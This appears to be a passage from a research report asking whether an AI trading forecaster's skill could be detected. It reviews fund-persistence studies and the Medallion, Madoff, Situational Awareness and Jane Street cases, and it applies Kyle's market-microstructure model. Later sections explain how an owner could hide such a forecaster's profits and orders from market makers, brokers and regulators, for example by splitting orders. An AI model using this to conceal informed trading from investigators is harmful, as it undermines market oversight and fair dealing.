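Slow valuation causes a milder error. A fund whose assets rarely trade must estimate their prices and may adjust the estimates gradually. If each reported return is the average of this month's true return and last month's, the long-run average stays the same but the volatility falls by 29 per cent. The Sharpe ratio and the t-statistic are then 1.41 times their correct values. Analysts can detect this smoothing because it makes returns in neighbouring months move together. Smoothing would matter little for a forecaster that trades shares or futures, since exchanges price those every day.

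Missing records are harder to correct for. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) describes how fund companies start new funds privately with their own money and open the successful ones to the public. Databases then include the early returns of the funds that opened but not those of the failures. Funds that close can also disappear from databases, which makes the remaining funds look better as a group.

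Some spectacular returns are typing errors. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) compared two leading databases of mutual funds and found that 3.3 per cent of the returns differed. In some cases a return of 10 per cent appeared as 10.0 instead of 0.10, which means 1,000 per cent.

### Do good records last?

If a fund's success comes from skill, it should tend to continue. The classic test is Carhart (1997), *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, which covers 1,892 US share funds from 1962 to 1993, including the third that had closed by the end. Each January, Carhart ranked the funds by the past year's return, then tracked them for the next year. In that next year, the top tenth beat the bottom tenth by about 8 percentage points.

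Very little of that gap came from skill among the top funds. Carhart attributed 4.6 points to the types of share the funds held, 0.7 to fees and 1.0 to trading costs. Most of the remainder came from unusually bad results among the worst funds. The most important type of share was one that had risen over the past year, because such shares tend to keep rising for a while. Carhart concluded that many top funds had just happened to own them. Measured only against the overall market, the top tenth of funds seemed to have an abnormal return of 2.6 per cent a year, but most of this disappeared when he allowed for these effects. More than 80 per cent of the funds in the top tenth dropped out of it the following year.

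Choi and Zhao (2021) reproduced Carhart's results for his own period but found no significant persistence from 1994 to 2018 (*Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*).

Ranking funds on a single year is a weak test, because one year's return is mostly noise. Another approach is to use each fund's whole history and estimate how many outstanding records luck would produce. Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005) did this in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* for 1,788 US share funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. They subtracted each fund's estimated abnormal return from its record, reshuffled what was left many times and counted how many funds did outstandingly well by chance. Luck alone should have given nine funds an abnormal return above 10 per cent a year after costs, but 29 funds had one. This suggests that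 about 20 of the 29 managers had some skill, though it doesn't show which ones.

Fama and French ran a similar test on 3,156 funds from 1984 to 2006 and found much less evidence of skill. They reshuffled the same months for every fund, to preserve the tendency of funds to rise and fall together. After fees, the fund that ranked just inside the top 1 per cent had a t-statistic of 2.47, while luck would have produced 2.45. Before fees the figures were 3.03 and 2.45, so some managers did have skill, but fees took nearly all the benefit. Fama and French estimated that only about 2.3 per cent of funds had a true abnormal return above 2.5 per cent a year before fees. On the bell curve they fitted, a fund with a true abnormal return of 10 per cent a year would be eight standard deviations above the average. A far better forecaster that ran an ordinary mutual fund should therefore have been an extreme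 outlier.

In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) tried to settle the disagreement by testing both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds were skilled. The method of Kosowski and colleagues found skill too often, even when no fund had any. Fama and French's method often missed skill, even when some funds had large abnormal returns. It did so because funds with very short histories produced huge t-statistics by chance in the reshuffled data, which made real ones look ordinary. When Harvey and Liu corrected this, the evidence for skill fell between the two earlier results. One of their remedies is to leave out funds with fewer than 60 months of returns, which would exclude a fund launched in late 2026 until late 2031. That is a serious drawback for anyone looking for a new AI system.

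The latest figures come from the *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* for the end of 2025, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues at the index company S&P Dow Jones Indices. It followed the 505 funds that were in the top quarter of all actively managed US share funds in 2021. None stayed there in each of the next four years, although about two would have done so by chance. Among funds that invest in large companies, 4.5 per cent of those in the top half stayed there in all four years, against 6.25 per cent by chance. The company has a financial interest in these results, because it profits when investors choose index funds over active managers. Staying in the top quarter for four more years is also a very demanding test. A manager with an even chance of reaching the top quarter each year would fail it 94 per cent of the time.

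The same data look different over shorter periods. Of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29 per cent stayed there for the next two years, more than four times what chance would produce. Skill probably doesn't explain this either. Of the funds in the bottom quarter over the three years to 2022, 49 per cent were in the top quarter over the next three, while only 6 per cent of the earlier leaders stayed there. Luck would not produce such a reversal, and lasting skill would have kept the earlier leaders on top. Most likely, investors began to favour a different type of share.

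Hedge funds have a better record. *Do Hedge Funds Deliver Alpha?* (Kosowski, Naik and Teo, 2005) found that luck could not explain the top funds' results and that good performance persisted from one year to the next. Because many hedge funds have short histories, the paper used a Bayesian method, which combines a fund's own returns with other information. Ranking funds this way widened the later gap in abnormal returns between the best and worst tenths by 5.5 percentage points a year. *Do Hot Hands Exist Among Hedge Fund Managers?* (Jagannathan, Malakhov and Novikov, 2006; journal version 2010) compared funds with others of the same style and allowed for stale prices and for funds that had left the database. It found significant persistence among superior funds and little among inferior ones, the reverse of Carhart's pattern.

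*Decreasing Returns to Scale has Eroded Hedge Fund Performance Persistence* (Bollen, Joenväärä and Kauppila, 2024) repeated both studies and found that top funds still tended to stay ahead. But the persistence that investors could have exploited at the time had weakened substantially, and only the Bayesian method detected it. *Is stellar hedge fund performance for real?* found persistence over three years, but often in small funds that were effectively closed to new money. It also estimated that standard methods may overstate the average top fund's abnormal return by 41 per cent.

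### What outside money does to a good record

Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, argue that a fund manager's failure to sustain high returns is not evidence against skill. Investors respond to good returns by giving the manager more money. The manager has a limited number of good ideas, and larger trades move prices more, so the return on each dollar falls. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no more than they would get from an index fund.

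Suppose a manager's ideas earn 5 per cent a year above the index before trading costs, the fee is 1 per cent, and costs rise by 1 percentage point for every $1 billion under management. At $1 billion, investors can expect to beat the index by 3 per cent. They add money until the fund reaches $4 billion, where costs are 4 per cent and their expected advantage is zero. The manager is as skilled as before and collects $40 million a year in fees, but the fund's published returns after fees look ordinary.

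The manager could do better by actively investing only $2.5 billion, which gives the largest total gain after costs, $62.5 million a year. In Berk and Green's model, the fund can still accept more money and put the excess in the index. When the fund's total size reaches $6.25 billion, the 1 per cent fee equals the whole $62.5 million gain, and investors again expect no advantage.

A firm that trades only its owners' money would also stop at $2.5 billion, but no outside investors would dilute its return. It would beat the index by 2.5 per cent a year for as long as its ideas worked, or by 4.5 per cent if it had only $500 million. A private firm's percentage return can stay high even when a public fund with the same skill looks average, so the lack of extraordinary mutual funds in the databases is poor evidence that nobody has extraordinary skill.

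How well the model describes actual funds is doubtful. In an earlier version, Berk and Green (2002) estimated that 80 per cent of active managers had enough skill to earn back their fees. *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) gave the model some support by estimating that 75 per cent of funds had an abnormal return of zero after expenses. It also found a significant share of funds with positive abnormal returns before 1996 but almost none by 2006.

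Fama and French reject most of the model's predictions about returns. In their data, the average fund lagged comparable index investments by nearly 1 per cent a year after fees. They also object that active investors as a group cannot beat the market before costs, because one active investor's gain is another's loss. Farnsworth (2025) adds, in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, that the model mishandles cases where investment returns move a fund away from its best size. Despite these objections, a skilled fund can still grow until its percentage return looks ordinary, even if many unskilled funds fail to cover their fees.

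### Measuring skill in dollars

Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that percentages are the wrong measure and that skill should be judged by the money a fund extracts from the market. They define value added as

value added = fund size × (return before fees − return on comparable index funds).

In the example above, the $6.25 billion public fund and the $2.5 billion private firm both add $62.5 million a year, but only the private firm's owners beat the index. Peter Lynch's career at the Magellan fund also shows how much the choice of measure matters. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by 2 per cent a month on about $40 million, which added less than $1 million a month. In his last five he beat it by only 0.2 per cent a month, but on assets that grew to more than $10 billion, so the value he added rose to more than $20 million a month.

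Berk and van Binsbergen applied this measure to about 6,000 US mutual funds between 1977 and 2011. The average fund added $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars, about half of it from diversification rather than from picking shares or timing the market. The median fund lost money. Differences between funds persisted for as long as ten years, much longer than most studies of percentage returns had found. A manager's current fee income predicted future value added better than past value added did, which suggests that investors recognise skill and act on it. Outsiders cannot invest in a private firm, so they have no such clue about its skill.

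A very good forecaster's dollar profits could stand out. A mutual fund at the 99th percentile added $7.8 million a month, or roughly $180 million a year in today's money. The forecaster with a 1 per cent edge in 100 large shares would make about $3.7 billion a year, some 20 times as much. With a 0.5 per cent edge and orders cut to a quarter of the most profitable size, it would make about $230 million a year, not far above the 99th-percentile fund.

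### Who could run the test

All of these studies rely on returns that funds publish or report to databases, and a private trading firm does neither. Its owners could run the test themselves on its daily profits. They would have to show investors some record of returns if they took outside money, but a firm that can finance its own trades doesn't need outside money.

A broker could test the record of the trades it handles for the firm. If the firm spreads its bets evenly across four brokers, each sees a quarter of the bets and half the Sharpe ratio, so each needs four times as long to reach the same result. For a firm with a ratio of 2, the wait for an expected t of 5 rises from about six years to 25. For one with a ratio of 20, it rises only from 23 days to three months, so splitting the bets hides a modest advantage much better than an enormous one. A broker that found a t of 5 would have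 good evidence against luck, but a client who traded on stolen information could produce the same record. The public can run the test only where individual accounts are visible, as they are on some prediction markets.

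## What did past funds with extraordinary returns turn out to be?

Extraordinary returns had very different causes in four well-documented cases. They came from skill at Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, fraud at Bernard Madoff's firm, and a bet with borrowed money at Situational Awareness. In the fourth case, India's market regulator accuses the trading firm Jane Street of earning part of its profits by manipulation, which the firm denies.

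### Medallion: real profits from a secret method

The mathematician Jim Simons founded Renaissance, whose Medallion fund began trading in 1988. The fund's record is public mainly because the journalist Gregory Zuckerman printed it in *The Man Who Solved the Market*, his 2019 book about Simons. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims*, Medallion averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) puts the return after costs at 35 to 40 per cent a year. The gap is wide because fees rose to 5 per cent of assets and 44 per cent of profits.

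In 2019 the finance professor Bradford Cornell tried to explain Medallion's returns. Part of his analysis, summarised in LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, compares the fund with an imaginary investor who always knew when to be in the stock market. Perfect timing would have earned 39.8 per cent a year, compounded. Medallion earned 63.3 per cent before fees, enough to turn $100 into about $400 million if the fund had let profits accumulate. The comparison makes Medallion look better than it should, because the fund borrowed heavily and held thousands of short-term positions, including bets on falling prices. But it does show that Medallion's returns weren't simply the ordinary reward for holding shares. In 2008, when US shares lost more than a third of their value, the fund gained 82 per cent after fees.

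Zuckerman finds the record less puzzling. In comments quoted in The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, he emphasises cheap borrowing, which steady returns made possible, along with talented staff, better data and a willingness to limit the fund's size. His book also quotes Robert Mercer, one of Simons's successors, saying that the firm was right on 50.75 per cent of its trades. By Grinold's law, a fund with that win rate would need about 18,000 independent even-money bets a year to reach an information ratio of 2, and Medallion made tens of millions of trades. Its record therefore looks more like the result of a huge number of tiny edges than of forecasts far more accurate than the market's.

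Medallion's size limit mattered as much as its edge. In the 2010s the fund held about $10 billion and paid out its profits. If it had kept them and continued to earn 40 per cent a year, it would have had $289 billion after ten years, but its own price impact would have ruined the strategy long before then. Renaissance also ran larger funds for outside investors. Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane", as Institutional Investor reported. Someone who judged Renaissance only by those funds would have missed Medallion's trading record, one of the best in history.

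Medallion closed to new outside investors in 1993 and had returned the remaining outsiders' money by 2005, but news of its success had already spread. Early investors knew their own returns. Staff left, and in 2003 Renaissance sued two researchers who had joined the rival hedge fund Millennium, accusing them of taking trade secrets. In 2008, according to Fortune (2024), another fund manager ranked Simons with John Maynard Keynes and Warren Buffett among the few people who had changed how we view markets. Competitors tried to copy Medallion's results, but Simons refused to describe the method in detail.

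The strongest independent evidence that Medallion's profits were real came from a tax dispute. Deutsche Bank and Barclays held the shares that Medallion traded, and Renaissance bought options whose value depended on the profits. By keeping each option for more than a year, Renaissance could report gains on very short trades as long-term gains, which the US taxes at a lower rate. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2014 that the arrangement had produced about $34 billion in profits. In 2021 Renaissance's current and former executives agreed to pay as much as $7 billion to settle with the tax authority. The banks' records showed that the trades had taken place, and the executives were unlikely to have agreed to pay billions in tax on invented profits.

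Medallion made more than $100 billion in 31 years by Zuckerman's count, or about $3.4 billion a year. That is close to the $3.7 billion a year that the imaginary forecaster with a 1 per cent edge would make. Medallion's success was known for decades, but its rivals could not work out its method. A firm with a secret AI forecaster might likewise become known for its remarkable success while its method stayed unknown.

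### Madoff: returns that were too smooth

Madoff's returns were much lower than Medallion's and even steadier. Fairfield Sentry, the largest fund that passed investors' money to him, reported gains of 10 to 11 per cent a year from late 1990 to October 2008, with a volatility of about 2.5 per cent. That gives a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 and a t-statistic of more than 10, compared with about 11 for Medallion's yearly returns before fees. The test correctly rules out luck in both cases, but it cannot show that Medallion's returns were real and Madoff's were made up.

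Harry Markopolos, an options specialist in Boston, studied Madoff's record in 1999 because his employer wanted a product that could compete with Madoff's. Madoff said he bought shares in large US companies and put options, which pay out when prices fall. He said he paid for the puts by selling call options, which meant giving up part of the gain when prices rose. This combination limits losses and gains, but within those limits its value should still rise and fall with the market, and Madoff's returns hardly did. Markopolos told Congress in 2009 that the record he first examined had three losing months out of 87, while the S&P 500 had 28. He calculated that the correlation between Madoff's returns and the market was only 0.06.

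Markopolos's second argument used market data. Madoff claimed to manage so much money that protecting it would have required more options on the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, than existed on the exchange. If he had bought options privately from banks instead, the banks would have needed to protect themselves in the public market, and Markopolos argued that the cost would have consumed the returns.

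Markopolos considered two explanations. Madoff also ran one of the largest market makers in US shares, so he might have been trading ahead of his customers' orders, which is illegal but would have produced real profits. Or he might have been running a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. In a 2005 memo to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Markopolos judged the Ponzi scheme much more likely. The memo was one of several warnings he sent between 2000 and 2008.

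In May 2001 the trade publication *MAR/Hedge* and the financial weekly *Barron's* also reported doubts about Madoff's returns. Renaissance, a leading trading firm that had some money with Madoff, examined his trading in 2003, and one of its managers also concluded that the options market was too small for the trades he claimed to be making. The firm cut its investment by about half. SEC examiners found the internal emails about this during a routine inspection of Renaissance in 2004, so the agency had a second, independent warning.

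The SEC's inspector general explained in 2009 why these warnings had failed. The staff had little experience of such cases, and several distrusted Markopolos, who was a competitor and had no inside knowledge of Madoff's firm. Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq. Examiners mostly investigated whether he was trading ahead of customers, and two SEC offices were examining him at the same time without knowing it until he told them. When examiners caught him contradicting himself, they usually accepted his next explanation.

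One request for records would probably have exposed Madoff. In 2006 he gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company, which records who holds US shares, and expected to be caught, but they never followed up. The inspector general later found that in January 2005 one of Madoff's client funds supposedly had about $2.5 billion with him in shares of large US companies, while the Depository Trust Company's records showed less than $18 million for his whole firm.

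Investors, not regulators, ended Madoff's fraud when they asked for about $7 billion back during the 2008 financial crisis and he did not have it. He confessed to his sons that December, and they reported him. His customers' statements showed a total of about $65 billion, nearly all of it imaginary. The case is a poor guide to how hard a real forecaster would be to find, because the clearest sign of Madoff's fraud was the absence of trades. A real forecaster's trades would be in the records, so checking for trades, which would have exposed Madoff, would clear the forecaster of this kind of fraud.

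### Situational Awareness: a correct forecast is not enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024 to invest in companies that would benefit from rapid progress in AI. The fund was famous almost from the start. Fortune (2025) reported in October that some people thought he succeeded because he was a rare genius who understood the coming of humanlike AI better than anyone else, while others, including former colleagues, thought he was a lucky novice.

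On 24 July 2026 Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had gained 439 per cent after fees in the first half of the year. By then the shares it held were falling quickly. Lenders demanded more collateral, and on 30 July the fund completed an emergency sale to the hedge fund firm Citadel. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that Citadel bought most of the fund's $16 billion of listed shares at a 10 per cent discount, in less than 24 hours. The fund lost 67 per cent in July, according to an investor letter seen by Sen and Saini (2026).

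Brown (2026), in *Hedge fund's 439% return should have been the warning*, argues that the gain itself pointed to leverage and luck. Brown, a former head of financial market research at the investment firm AQR, assumes that a portfolio of AI shares really could earn 40 per cent a year more than cash, with a volatility of 50 per cent. The version of the Kelly rule for investments like these gives

best leverage = edge / volatility² = 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6

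growth rate = edge² / (2 × volatility²) = 0.16 / 0.50 = 0.32 a year.

The fund should therefore hold $1.60 of shares for every dollar of its own. Its growth rate over half a year is 0.16, or a typical gain of 17 per cent, but luck makes actual results vary widely around that figure. Brown calculates that such a fund would double its money in six months about once every three years and triple it about once every ten, but would gain 439 per cent less than once a century.

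This conclusion depends on how much skill is assumed. Brown's figures imply a Sharpe ratio of 0.8, which is generous for a portfolio built around a single theme. The growth rate above is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, so it rises quickly with skill. With a true Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 and the best leverage, a typical six-month gain would be 439 per cent. A superior forecaster with many unrelated bets might reach that ratio, so the size of the return alone does not rule one out.

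The fund's holdings are better evidence. 张 reports in *爆仓前最后一个月，“AI股神”加仓美光、闪迪*, citing a regulatory filing, that the fund had increased its stakes in the memory-chip makers Micron and Sandisk to about $11 billion, roughly a quarter of its net assets, and reduced its bets against other chip companies. Micron's shares then fell 29 per cent in July, and Sandisk's fell 47 per cent. Such a concentrated bet on shares that tend to fall together makes a Sharpe ratio of 2.6 hard to believe.

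The loss also suggests that the fund was taking much more risk than Brown's formula recommends. With leverage of 1.6 and his other assumptions, the chance of losing 67 per cent in a month is less than one in a million. Extreme months are more common than a bell curve implies, and the discounted sale made the loss worse, but neither seems enough to explain such a large loss at that leverage. Brown published his calculation four days after the sale, when the outcome was already known. Some lenders had been more cautious earlier. The investment bank Jefferies had refused to act as the fund's broker because it was concerned about how the fund hedged its positions, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

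None of this shows that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company and formerly one of the fund's main holdings, rose 47 per cent in the five trading sessions before The Daily Upside's article on the sale. By then Citadel owned most of the shares. Situational Awareness was still up 88.5 per cent for the year at the end of September, because it had gained 439 per cent before losing 65 per cent in the quarter. Some of his success may well have come from skill, but the record is too short, and too dependent on one idea, to show how much.

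The fund's fame seems to have made the crash worse. Aschenbrenner told investors that shares publicly associated with the fund had come under particular pressure, and he compared the process to a bank run. The owner of a secret forecaster would have the same reason to hide their positions, even if they did not mind being known as successful.

The fund has since begun to rebuild. *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (Hedgeweek, 2026) reports that it resumed trading listed shares in September and by the end of that month held more than $440 million of stock in SharonAI, an Australian cloud-computing company. SharonAI's shares fell 58 per cent in October, although the filing does not show whether the fund still owned them. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter dated 24 November in which Aschenbrenner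 told investors he was hiring a chief risk officer. The fund has stopped borrowing and betting against shares, though he expects to resume those bets one day and may borrow again, but less than before.

### Jane Street: a secret strategy revealed in court

Jane Street, which was also an investor in Situational Awareness, trades its owners' money and makes markets around the world. In early 2024 it was earning large profits from Indian options, and few outsiders knew. That April it sued Millennium and two traders who had moved there, accusing them of taking a valuable strategy. Jane Street told the court that its profits from the strategy had fallen by about half after Millennium began to compete. It tried to keep the details secret, but it came out at a hearing that the strategy involved Indian options, and the press reported that the strategy had earned about $1 billion in 2023.

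This is an example of the effect Mollick predicts. But Jane Street knew that two people who understood the strategy had just gone to a competitor, a clue that a secret AI's rivals would lack.

The press reports led the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) to start investigating in April 2024, according to its July 2025 order, which is reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). In July 2024, SEBI asked the exchange to examine Jane Street's trades, and it received the exchange's report in November. In December, SEBI noticed unusual volatility on the days when index options expired, and saw that a few traders were taking by far the largest risks on those days. The exchange warned Jane Street in February 2025. SEBI says the firm continued to take very large positions in May, and SEBI barred it from the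 market in July.

SEBI could see the profits in detail because it had account-level records. From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street's companies made about 365 billion rupees in India, or $4.3 billion according to Fortune (2025). They gained 433 billion rupees on index options and lost about 77 billion on shares and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date). SEBI used the daily profits to choose which days to study, but it stressed that profits alone are not a sign of illegality and based its accusations on the pattern of trades.

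The alleged manipulation relied on the difference in size between two connected markets. Bank Nifty is an index of 12 Indian bank shares. On 17 January 2024, trading in the index options that expired that day was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the shares. A trader who pushed up the share prices could therefore influence prices in a much larger market. SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought bank shares and futures that morning, which raised the index, and built a much larger options position that would profit if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. By SEBI's calculation, the firm lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and gained about 7.3 billion on the options.

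SEBI alleges that on other days Jane Street traded heavily near the close to move the index in favour of options it already held. SEBI calculated total unlawful gains of about 48 billion rupees ($570 million), or 13 per cent of the firm's Indian profits over the period. So even if SEBI is right about every day it identified, most of those profits may have come from lawful trading. The order is interim and SEBI is still investigating, so that share could change.

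Jane Street denied manipulation before India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026). It has described its trading as ordinary arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling an equivalent where it is expensive. If options implied a lower index than share prices did, an arbitrageur would sell the shares and buy the index through options, and would do the reverse if options implied a higher one. This kind of trading is lawful and keeps related prices in line. SEBI objects that Jane Street's options position on 17 January was about seven times as large as its position in shares and futures, so most of the options position was not offset.

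Jane Street also argues that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). The firm has asked for order records showing times, prices, quantities and the other side of each trade. SEBI replied that the firm already had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, 2026, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*).

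Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the tribunal finished hearing the request for records on 21 October 2026 and said it would decide later. The tribunal has not ruled on whether the firm manipulated the market. SEBI lifted the trading ban after Jane Street put the disputed gains in escrow, an account neither side can freely use. More than a year after the order, the two sides still disagree about what the trades were for, even though the trader's name, accounts and profits are all known. Investigators trying to show that a client used an AI forecaster would face a similar problem, because trading records show what someone bought and sold but rarely why.

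### Where the first clues came from

Market prices and volumes did not give the public its first clue in any of these cases. Medallion's investors and staff knew about its returns, Madoff and Aschenbrenner reported theirs to clients, and Jane Street's own lawsuit drew attention to its trading in India. Market data were more useful once someone had a particular firm to investigate. The size of the options market helped to show that Madoff's story was impossible, and the unusual expiry days SEBI identified gave it a reason to look more closely at Jane Street, which it was already examining.

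A secret forecaster's owner could avoid some of these leaks by taking no outside money, employing few people and never suing anyone. Borrowing could also expose the owner. Jane Street is private, but it told lenders about its losses from Situational Awareness while refinancing its debt, and *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) reported them in August.

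Very large profits also stand out less in a firm that already makes a lot of money. Jane Street earned $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025. A forecaster that made $3.7 billion a year would add less than a tenth to that total. The firm could attribute the increase to busy markets or better software, and outsiders would have little reason to doubt it.

These cases probably make discovery look easier than it is, because they cannot include a firm that has kept both its profits and its method secret. They are better evidence of how people explain extraordinary returns once they notice them. Madoff's investors mistook fraud for skill, and some of Aschenbrenner's admirers underestimated how much borrowed money contributed to his returns. If a real AI forecaster's returns became known, observers would have good reason to consider fraud, leverage and manipulation before an AI breakthrough.

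## How well can a better-informed trader hide in the order flow?

Even an owner who takes no outside money and never sues anyone has to send orders to a market, where market makers look for signs that a customer knows more than they do. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) introduced the standard mathematical model of this interaction. Kyle calls the better-informed trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same whether the trader's advantage comes from a stolen document or from careful reading of public ones.

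### One round of trading

In Kyle's simplest version, an informed trader knows what a share will be worth at the end of the day, and noise traders buy and sell random amounts. A market maker sees only the net order flow and sets one price for everyone. Because market makers compete, that price equals the best estimate of the share's value given that flow, so the market maker breaks even on average.

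Suppose the share costs $50 in the morning. Its value at the end of the day has a standard deviation of $2 around that price, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares around zero. The market maker raises the price by *λ* dollars for each share of net buying. If the trader buys *x* shares that are really worth *v* each, then

expected profit = *x* × (*v* − 50 − *λx*).

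The noise traders' orders also move the price, but they are as likely to help the trader as to hurt it, so they don't affect its average profit. That average is highest at *x* = (*v* − 50) / 2*λ*, where the trader's own order moves the price halfway from 50 to *v*.

The market maker sets *λ* by estimating how much the share's value tends to rise with each extra share of net buying. If *λ* is small, the trader buys more, which makes the orders more informative and gives the market maker a reason to raise *λ*. Only one pair of rules fits together. Writing *s* for the uncertainty about value and *n* for the amount of noise trading, both as standard deviations,

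shares bought per dollar of mispricing = *n* / *s*

*λ* = *s* / 2*n*

expected profit = *s* × *n* / 2.

In the example, the trader buys 5,000 shares for every dollar the share is underpriced, and the price rises by $1 for every 10,000 shares of net buying. If the true value is $53, the trader buys 15,000 shares, pushes the price to $51.50 on average and expects to make $22,500. Averaged over all possible values, the expected profit is $10,000 a round, all of it from the noise traders.

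Trading halves the variance of the value from 4 to 2, so the standard deviation falls from $2 to $1.41. The variance always falls by half, however much noise trading there is, because the trader places larger orders when there is more of it. The dollar figures are only illustrations, because price impact in Kyle's model is proportional to order size, while impact measured on the Tokyo exchange grew with the square root of order size.

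### What the orders give away

The trader's typical order is 5,000 × 2 = 10,000 shares, the same size as the noise traders' typical net order. The trader's orders therefore double the variance of order flow and raise its standard deviation from 10,000 shares to about 14,100.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds that an informed trader is present and watches several rounds, each with a new and unrelated mispricing. If the trader is there, each round multiplies the odds of its presence by about 1.17 on average. After 20 rounds the odds are roughly 20 to 1, although in about one case in six the evidence would still suggest that no informed trader is present. An AI that forecasts many shares could produce 20 rounds in one day. If it halved every order, it would lose only a quarter of its profit, and the observer would need more than 200 rounds to reach the same odds.

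This test works only if the observer knows how much noise trading is normal. If noise traders alone could produce a standard deviation of 14,100 shares, the same orders would look ordinary. In practice the amount of noise trading changes, and *Insider trading, stochastic liquidity, and equilibrium prices* (Collin-Dufresne and Fos, 2016) extends Kyle's model to allow for changing liquidity.

Prices can supply some of the missing information. Back, Crotty and Li conclude in *Identifying Information Asymmetry in Securities Markets* that an observer needs both returns and order flow to measure how much private information a trader has. In Kyle's one-round model, net order flow has a correlation of 0.71 with the share's eventual value if an informed trader is present, and zero otherwise. An observer who later learned the true values could expect a t-statistic of about 4 for this correlation after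 20 rounds, without knowing anything about normal noise trading. But real markets already contain many informed traders, so the correlation would be above zero before any AI arrived.

It is also hard to tell from the orders how good the forecaster is. A forecaster usually estimates a share's value rather than knowing it, but Çetin (2018), in *Mathematics of Market Microstructure under Asymmetric Information*, explains that this kind of model needs only an informed guess. *s* then measures how far the trader's estimate typically lies from the price. If *s* is $1 instead of $2, the trader buys 10,000 shares per dollar of mispricing instead of 5,000. Its typical order is still 10,000 shares, but its expected profit falls from $10,000 to $5,000. A brilliant forecaster and a fairly good analyst would therefore produce the same pattern of orders, provided that market makers knew how good each one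 was and set their prices accordingly.

### Why splitting the order removes the clue

Kyle also worked out what happens when the trader can trade continuously through the day. The trader then buys a little at a time, at a rate proportional to the gap between the share's true value and its current price. In 1992 the economist Kerry Back made the mathematics of this version more rigorous and extended it to share values that don't follow a bell curve.

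Each of the trader's orders is tiny compared with the noise. If the share is $2 too cheap at the start of a 390-minute US trading day, the trader buys about 26 shares in the first minute, while the noise traders' net order in one minute has a standard deviation of about 500 shares. Halfway through the day, the trader trades twice as fast for each dollar of remaining mispricing as at the start, and with a tenth of the day left, ten times as fast.

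The informed trader's small orders on the same side don't make the day's net order flow stand out, because the trader also offsets the noise traders' orders. In this version, the price rises by $2 for every 10,000 shares of net buying, so moving it from $50 to $53 takes 15,000 shares. The informed trader buys 11,000 shares if the noise traders buy 4,000 over the day, and 19,000 if they sell 4,000. Across many days and many true values, the day's net order flow has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, the same as if the noise traders had traded alone.

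The market maker cannot predict the trader's next order either, because the current price is already the best estimate of the share's value. As far as the market maker knows, the trader is as likely to sell next as to buy. Çetin sets out the theorem behind this result. Subtracting the best prediction of a hidden signal from a noisy record leaves pure noise with the same variance as the original noise. Here the best prediction is zero, so the order flow looks like noise. The observer who reached odds of 20 to 1 in the one-round model would still have even odds here, even after 2,000 days.

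Splitting the order also doubles the expected profit to $20,000, because the trader buys the early shares before its later purchases have raised the price. By the end of the day, the price reflects everything the trader knows.

This disguise works only against someone who sees only the total order flow. Each of the trader's orders still tends to go in the same direction as the last, so anyone who can separate one account's orders from the rest could see the pattern. Real orders also have a minimum size and arrive at distinct moments, so a trader can only approximate the perfect disguise.

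### Wider spreads and faster rivals

In Kyle's model, market makers protect themselves by moving the price as orders arrive. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed in 1985 that they can also protect themselves in advance, through the gap between their buying and selling prices. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, and the market maker knows what fraction of them are informed. It sets its selling price as if the next customer wants to buy, which would be slightly good news about value, and its buying price as if the next customer wants to sell, which would be slightly bad news.

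The drug contract from the beginning of this report had a price of 60 cents, with the market maker buying at 59 and selling at 61. Suppose informed customers know whether the regulator will approve the drug, and everyone else is equally likely to buy or sell. Those prices let the market maker break even if about 2 per cent of customers are informed. If 10 per cent were informed, the market maker would have to buy at 55 cents and sell at 65. A widening spread is one of the few public signs of informed trading. But market makers widen the spread when they believe informed trading is more likely, so a trader nobody suspected would not affect it until losses changed the market makers' minds.

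Kyle's trader can be patient because nobody else has the same information. In 1992 Craig Holden and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam studied what happens when several traders share the same information. Each tries to trade before the others move the price. Gong and Liu (2011), in *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*, give formulas for two rounds of trading that can be used to calculate how much of the uncertainty about value disappears.

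| Traders with the same forecast | Uncertainty removed after round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|
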